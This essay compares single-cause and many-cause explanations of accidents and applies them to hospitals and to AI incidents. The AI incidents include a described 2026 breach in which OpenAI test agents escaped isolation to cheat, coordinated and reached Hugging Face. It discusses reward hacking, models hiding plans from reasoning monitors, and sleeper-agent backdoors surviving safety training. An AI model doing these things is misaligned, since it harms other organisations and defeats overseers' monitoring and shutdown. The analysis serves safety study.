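The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a similar question about political forecasters. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected predictions from 284 experts over nearly two decades and compared them with what happened. Using Isaiah Berlin's terms, he called experts "hedgehogs" if they explained the world through one big idea and "foxes" if they combined many ideas. The foxes were more accurate than the hedgehogs, though simple statistical rules beat both groups. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away awkward facts.

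Tetlock classified people's habits of thought, not the number of causes in an event, so his findings don't show that many-cause explanations will predict AI incidents better. Perrow explains accidents by many causes, but he is a hedgehog because he attributes them all to complexity and tight coupling. His forecast of frequent accidents after Three Mile Island is the sort of overconfident prediction that Tetlock's hedgehogs made. A fox could consider several theories about the Cruise dragging and still conclude that one bad rule caused it.

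Tetlock's questions also had clear answers within a few years, and he asked enough of them that a forecaster could score well by being roughly right most of the time. A forecaster who dismisses every warning of an unprecedented catastrophe will do well by that standard until one occurs. Tetlock's method of asking for probabilities on precise questions carries over best to AI, but neither Omohundro nor Maas gave probabilities. His results are also a reason to distrust anyone, on either side, whose confidence rests on a single theory.

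### The cases compared

The table shows which kind of explanation would have better predicted each event. A dagger (†) marks a judgement based on something a person wrote or built before the event. The other judgements depend on working out afterwards what each kind of explanation would have predicted, so they are more prone to hindsight bias.

| Case | Kind of behaviour | Conditions for harm | How often and how badly | Change that would prevent it |
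|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Single-chain†: operators would cut back the pumps | Single-chain†: an engineer had described how the accident would unfold | Neither | Single-chain†: tell operators to leave the pumps on |
| Uber, 2018 | Many-cause†: people stop watching reliable automation | Many-cause: no other safeguard was working | Neither | Many-cause: keep any one of several safeguards |
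| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Single-chain: make the car wait for a person |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Single-chain†: the model would chase approval | Many-cause: several changes combined, with no test for flattery | Neither | Single-chain, in part: rely less on approval |
| Grok, 2025 | Many-cause†: a bot on a social network would post hate speech | Many-cause†: little oversight of posts | Many-cause, in part†: low damage | Both: remove the instructions, or check posts |
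| Hugging Face, 2026 | Single-chain†: agents would break out to cheat | Many-cause: weak isolation and neglected warnings | Neither | Both†: train models not to cheat, or isolate them |

Single-chain forecasts predicted behaviour best when a system was pursuing a score or users' approval, as Christiano's account of easily measured goals would also suggest. They were little help with Uber's software, whose failure to recognise a pedestrian served no goal. Many-cause forecasts were better at predicting the conditions for harm, partly because theories about combinations of causes focus more on conditions. But the result could have been the opposite if capable agents had caused serious damage as often in well-protected environments as in badly protected ones.

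Nobody predicted the frequency of incidents well. To estimate it, a forecaster needs to know how many times a system ran without doing harm. That number can't be derived from a general theory of either kind, and hardly any developer had published such a figure until Anthropic counted its transcripts.

People who had seen a particular system go wrong gave the most precise warnings, and they did not need a general theory of accidents to do so. Examples include the engineer who investigated Davis-Besse and the team at OpenAI that tried the flattering update.

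## What each explanation would have people fix first

A company that has had an accident, or wants to avoid one, cannot fix everything at once. If one cause dominates, most of the effort should go to fixing it. People who expect catastrophe to come from misaligned superintelligence therefore want developers to solve alignment, or to stop building more powerful systems until someone does. If an accident requires several causes together, removing any one of them is enough to prevent it, so the company should start with the one it can remove most cheaply and reliably.

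In the earlier example of three factors, if A dominates and needs only B or C to go with it, removing B lowers the chance of the outcome only from 9.9% to 9%, because C is usually present. A company that wrongly thought all three were necessary might remove B because that was cheap, and would gain almost nothing. The dominant cause may also be hard to remove, like the gene for phenylketonuria.

### What hospitals do after an accident

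Hospitals have long used explanations of accidents to decide what to fix. Since 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required a root cause analysis after the most serious accidents. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, read 302 of these analyses from one large teaching hospital, covering 2001 to 2008. For each analysis, six to eight people typically met once or twice and then agreed on a report.

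Only 106 of the analyses proposed any changes. The most common proposals were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reminders of existing policy (15.2%). These shares are uncertain because the paper gives two different totals for the number of proposals. Safety engineers consider training and reminders weak remedies because they depend on people remembering what to do. They prefer to remove the hazard through design or, failing that, to put a physical guard in front of it.

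After a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, the investigators wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. The hospital analysed every case, but staff kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years. There might have been more cases without the analyses, and Kellogg and colleagues say no trial has tested whether the process works.

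*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar failure. A surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that staff had not double-checked properly. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained its staff, improved its paperwork and put up a poster. A year later, a different surgeon chose the wrong lens for another patient.

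Peerally and colleagues think the name "root cause analysis" is part of the problem, because it implies a single cause. They also criticise techniques such as asking "why?" five times, which tend to produce a simple linear story. According to AHRQ's *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from the US government's agency for healthcare research, some people would rename the process "systems analysis".

A new name might not help much. The lens investigators found two causes, but none of the remedies that Peerally and colleagues list would have kept the second lens out of the room. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 recent investigations from 56 Australian health services. Nearly all the investigators said they had taken a systems approach, yet 47% of the contributing factors they named concerned the people involved,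 and in 32 investigations they named no other kind. Bowditch and colleagues rated 6% of the recommendations as strong, 51% as medium and 43% as weak. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023), an international review, found that under 7% of recommendations were strong or aimed at the system.

### One remedy for an accident with many causes

Vincristine is a cancer drug that doctors must inject into a vein. If they inject it into the fluid around the spine, it nearly always kills the patient. The mistake is possible because many of the same patients need other drugs injected there, and those come in syringes.

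Toft's (2001) *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre* investigated one such death in Nottingham, England, and made 48 recommendations. A summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning lists separate prescription charts, training, more checks, clearer labels and a new spinal needle that would not connect to a syringe meant for a vein. American experts found a similar range of causes. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* mentions wrong labels, treatment outside normal hours, inexperienced staff and the habit of bringing both kinds of drug into the room together. But every reported case had involved vincristine in a syringe.

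The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, therefore recommended a single change, diluting vincristine in a small bag. The bag holds far too much liquid to inject into the spine, and trying to do so would be physically awkward. According to the Joint Commission's *Eliminating vincristine administration events* (2017, updated 2023), accidental spinal injections of the drug have become rarer in the United States, mostly because national organisations promoted a barrier of this kind. The Joint Commission gives no yearly counts, so the size of the improvement is unclear, but it is plausible that the barrier caused it.

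The syringe was one necessary factor among many, and it was easy to remove. It passes only half of the dominance test, because doctors had often given vincristine by syringe without harming anyone. A hospital that uses bags is much safer even if its labels are still poor and its staff still tired. Toft's explanation can be right about the many causes even if the 48 recommendations are not equally urgent.

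Even this remedy spread slowly. The institute's president and his colleagues recommended diluting the drug in 2001, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not remove the syringe from the official instructions until 2020. In 2021, 94% of American hospitals said they fully complied. In a 2015 survey of centres in 42 countries, 31% still used syringes, mainly because staff worried about the drug leaking into tissue or wanted a faster treatment.

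### Defence in depth, with numbers

When no single remedy is reliable enough, engineers use defence in depth. Suppose a company has four safeguards against dangerous actions by an AI agent, and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, all four will miss one dangerous action in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a single cause defeats all four safeguards in 1% of cases, and that they fail independently in the rest. About 1% of dangerous actions now get through, a hundred times as many as before. Testing the safeguards one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because each would miss 10.9% of dangerous actions instead of 10%.

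The common cause also changes which improvements are worth buying.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Four independent safeguards | 0.01% |
| The same four, with a common cause that defeats them all 1% of the time | 1.01% |
| Each safeguard made twice as reliable outside the common cause | 1.00% |
| A fifth safeguard that the common cause also defeats | 1.00% |
| The common cause made half as frequent | 0.51% |
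| A fifth safeguard that the common cause does not affect | 0.10% |

Even a fifth safeguard that missed half of all dangerous actions would halve the total if the common cause did not affect it. That is as good as halving the common cause, and much better than perfecting the four safeguards the company already has.

### Whether alignment methods fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the main methods for aligning AI have weaknesses in common. They compare seven methods against seven "failure modes", meaning conditions in which a method has a real chance of failing. The conditions are:

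- The method costs more than companies are willing to pay.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in a sudden jump.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

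The table counts the weaknesses in Dung and Mai's own chart.

| Method | How it is supposed to work | Weaknesses, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they like | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
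| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representation of, say, honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easy ones for AI helpers, then trains a model on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not act | 1, and 2 unclear |

The three methods at the top are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so using all three adds much less protection than three independent safeguards would. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only weakness that clearly affects both is dangerous carry-over to new situations, which affects six of the seven methods. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two can be combined.

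The counts are rough. In their text, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would give it four weaknesses instead of two. Two methods that are both vulnerable to deception could also still fail on different occasions, so counting shared weaknesses doesn't measure how correlated their failures are. The comparison leaves out monitoring, safety tests and rules for companies, some of which may fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They advise companies to develop dangerous systems more cautiously if the safeguards' failures turn out to be highly correlated, and they say a method with unusual weaknesses can deserve research money even if it fails more often.

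A capable misaligned system could itself be the common cause of several safeguards failing. Safeguards may fail independently against random faults, but a system that wanted to avoid correction could get through training, safety tests and monitoring by behaving well whenever it suspected that someone was watching. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger. Human feedback, training on good examples and training on adversarial prompts, used together, could not reliably remove this hidden habit. Because the researchers planted the habit, the experiment shows that these methods can share a weakness, but not how often models would develop such habits on their own.

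More attempts make this worse. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of getting past all four independent safeguards, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 separate attempts will succeed. The tests that led to the Hugging Face breach involved tens of thousands of agents.

### What OpenAI repaired

After the breach, OpenAI announced a long list of remedies under three headings: security and monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The table sorts them by the seven contributing factors.

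| Factor | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Scoring how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did |
| Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks | Rewarding agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping |
| Unauthorised communication | Training agents to stay within their task and permissions; more isolated test environments |
| Adopting one another's goals | Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions |
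| Missing safeguards | Monitoring the written reasoning of capable models in all training and tests that involve tools |
| Flaws in the shared software | Network controls designed so that one break-in is not enough to reach the internet; continuous simulated attacks |
| Failure to escalate warnings | Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart; automatic alerts |

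This list fits a many-cause explanation, since OpenAI is working on every factor at once. The training remedies address the model's habits, and the others address how the company runs its tests, so together they cover both main causes of the breach.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is one of the easiest repairs and could be among the most useful. If the rule had covered the alert of 27 June, judging the agents' behaviour tolerable would not have been enough reason to let the test continue.

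But several of these safeguards depend on the same monitors, which read the model's written reasoning and trigger the alerts that start the 30 minutes. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut a system down automatically. If a model learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, the monitors, alerts and shutdown could all fail together. Network isolation is valuable because it works whether or not the model reveals its plans. OpenAI also uses its own models to look for holes in that isolation, which is efficient but would be a weakness if those models had a reason not to report what they found.

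OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. The pause gave staff time to work on all the factors, though it did not itself fix any of them. OpenAI says the pause came at significant cost.

### Looking for hazards before an accident

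All these repairs came after the breach. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on Leveson's STAMP, is a method for finding hazards in advance. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains how to apply it to AI. Analysts first decide which losses matter and which conditions could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of every person, organisation or program that controls something, showing the instructions it gives and the feedback it receives. For each control action, they then ask whether it would be dangerous to take it, omit it or take it at the wrong time. Finally they work out how each dangerous case could arise and turn the answers into safety requirements.

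For OpenAI's tests, the loss might be a break-in at another company, and the hazardous condition might be an agent that can reach outside systems. The on-call staff are one of the controllers, and stopping a test is one of their control actions. Failing to stop a test would be dangerous while agents are evading their restrictions. That could happen if staff saw the agents' messages to one another but did not understand them, or did not know they had the authority to stop the test. The resulting requirement would look much like the 30-minute rule. This is easy to work out afterwards, and doing so does not show that analysts would have thought of it in May.

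Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a simple statistical model that warns doctors of infection in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that STPA's main steps worked for all three, with some adaptation, and wrote guidelines for other analysts. They report that the method can reveal hazards that build up from several separate problems, and that it links each harm to people who could reduce it.

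Rismani and colleagues' study does not establish that STPA finds hazards other methods miss, because they judged it mainly from their own experience of using it. They argue that existing methods tend to examine a dataset, a model or a user's behaviour in isolation, which is a good reason to expect such an advantage. A proper test would give the same AI system to several teams using different methods and compare the hazards they found. STPA also takes time. For the insulin system, the lead author met researchers every month for eight months.

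### Resilience or a halt

Governments face the same choice. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the overarching approach to catastrophic risk should be resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt. One of their examples of adaptation is the new circuit breakers on stock trading after the 2010 "flash crash".

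Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They expect AI to cause harms such as inequality, as earlier technologies did, and halting AI development would do little to change the institutions behind those harms.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument leads to the opposite policy, which is to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence with current methods. If building one would kill everyone, nobody would be left to recover, so resilience would not help.

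Narayanan and Kapoor assume that risks come mainly from the use of AI rather than its development, so they are not very worried about how fast the technology improves. The Hugging Face breach counts against that assumption, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Slow adoption by other businesses did not protect Hugging Face. Still, Hugging Face survived the attack and OpenAI changed its controls, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope.

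A halt has the opposite weakness, because it might work well if everyone observed it, but many companies and countries would have reasons not to. Dung and Mai use the proposal to limit AI to its 2010 capabilities as an example of a safety measure that requires giving up too much to be practical. Hospitals took about twenty years to adopt a cheap bag for a drug that was killing patients. A halt would require far more of its participants, and a single defector might defeat it.

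The probability of catastrophe needed to justify a halt depends on how much harm each would do and how likely the halt is to work. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a halt would do 1 unit and always prevent the catastrophe. The halt is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 1%. If the halt would work only half the time, the threshold is 2%, and if it would also do 20 units of harm, the threshold is 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor do not give probabilities and describe their forecast as the median outcome. Someone could accept that forecast and still think catastrophe likely enough to justify a halt.

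### The cost of choosing wrongly

If people neglect a dominant cause, each repair works but accidents continue in a new form. This happened to OpenAI on a small scale in July, when its agents were back on the internet within days of a repair. A company can learn from such failures as long as they are small. But if the dominant cause is a tendency that becomes dangerous only in much more capable systems, years of successful repairs could make people confident just before the repairs stop working.

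Spreading effort over many causes has a different drawback, which is that many of the fixes may never be made. Peerally and colleagues report estimates that hospitals carry out between 45% and 70% of the actions their analyses recommend. At that rate, a hospital with Toft's 48 recommendations would complete between 22 and 34 of them. Holding a training session is much easier than developing a new spinal needle, so the strongest remedies may well be among those left undone.

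Responsibility can also disappear when many people contribute to an accident. Peerally and colleagues describe this "problem of many hands", in which nobody is responsible for the accident or for fixing what caused it. Hospitals often cannot change the equipment their suppliers sell, yet investigators may still make the hospital responsible for preventing the next accident. AI companies depend on one another in the same way. OpenAI ran another company's software inside its test environment, and a single contractor's mistake led to break-ins by models from three developers. In cases like these, a list of contributing factors is of little use until each factor has an owner with the authority to change it.
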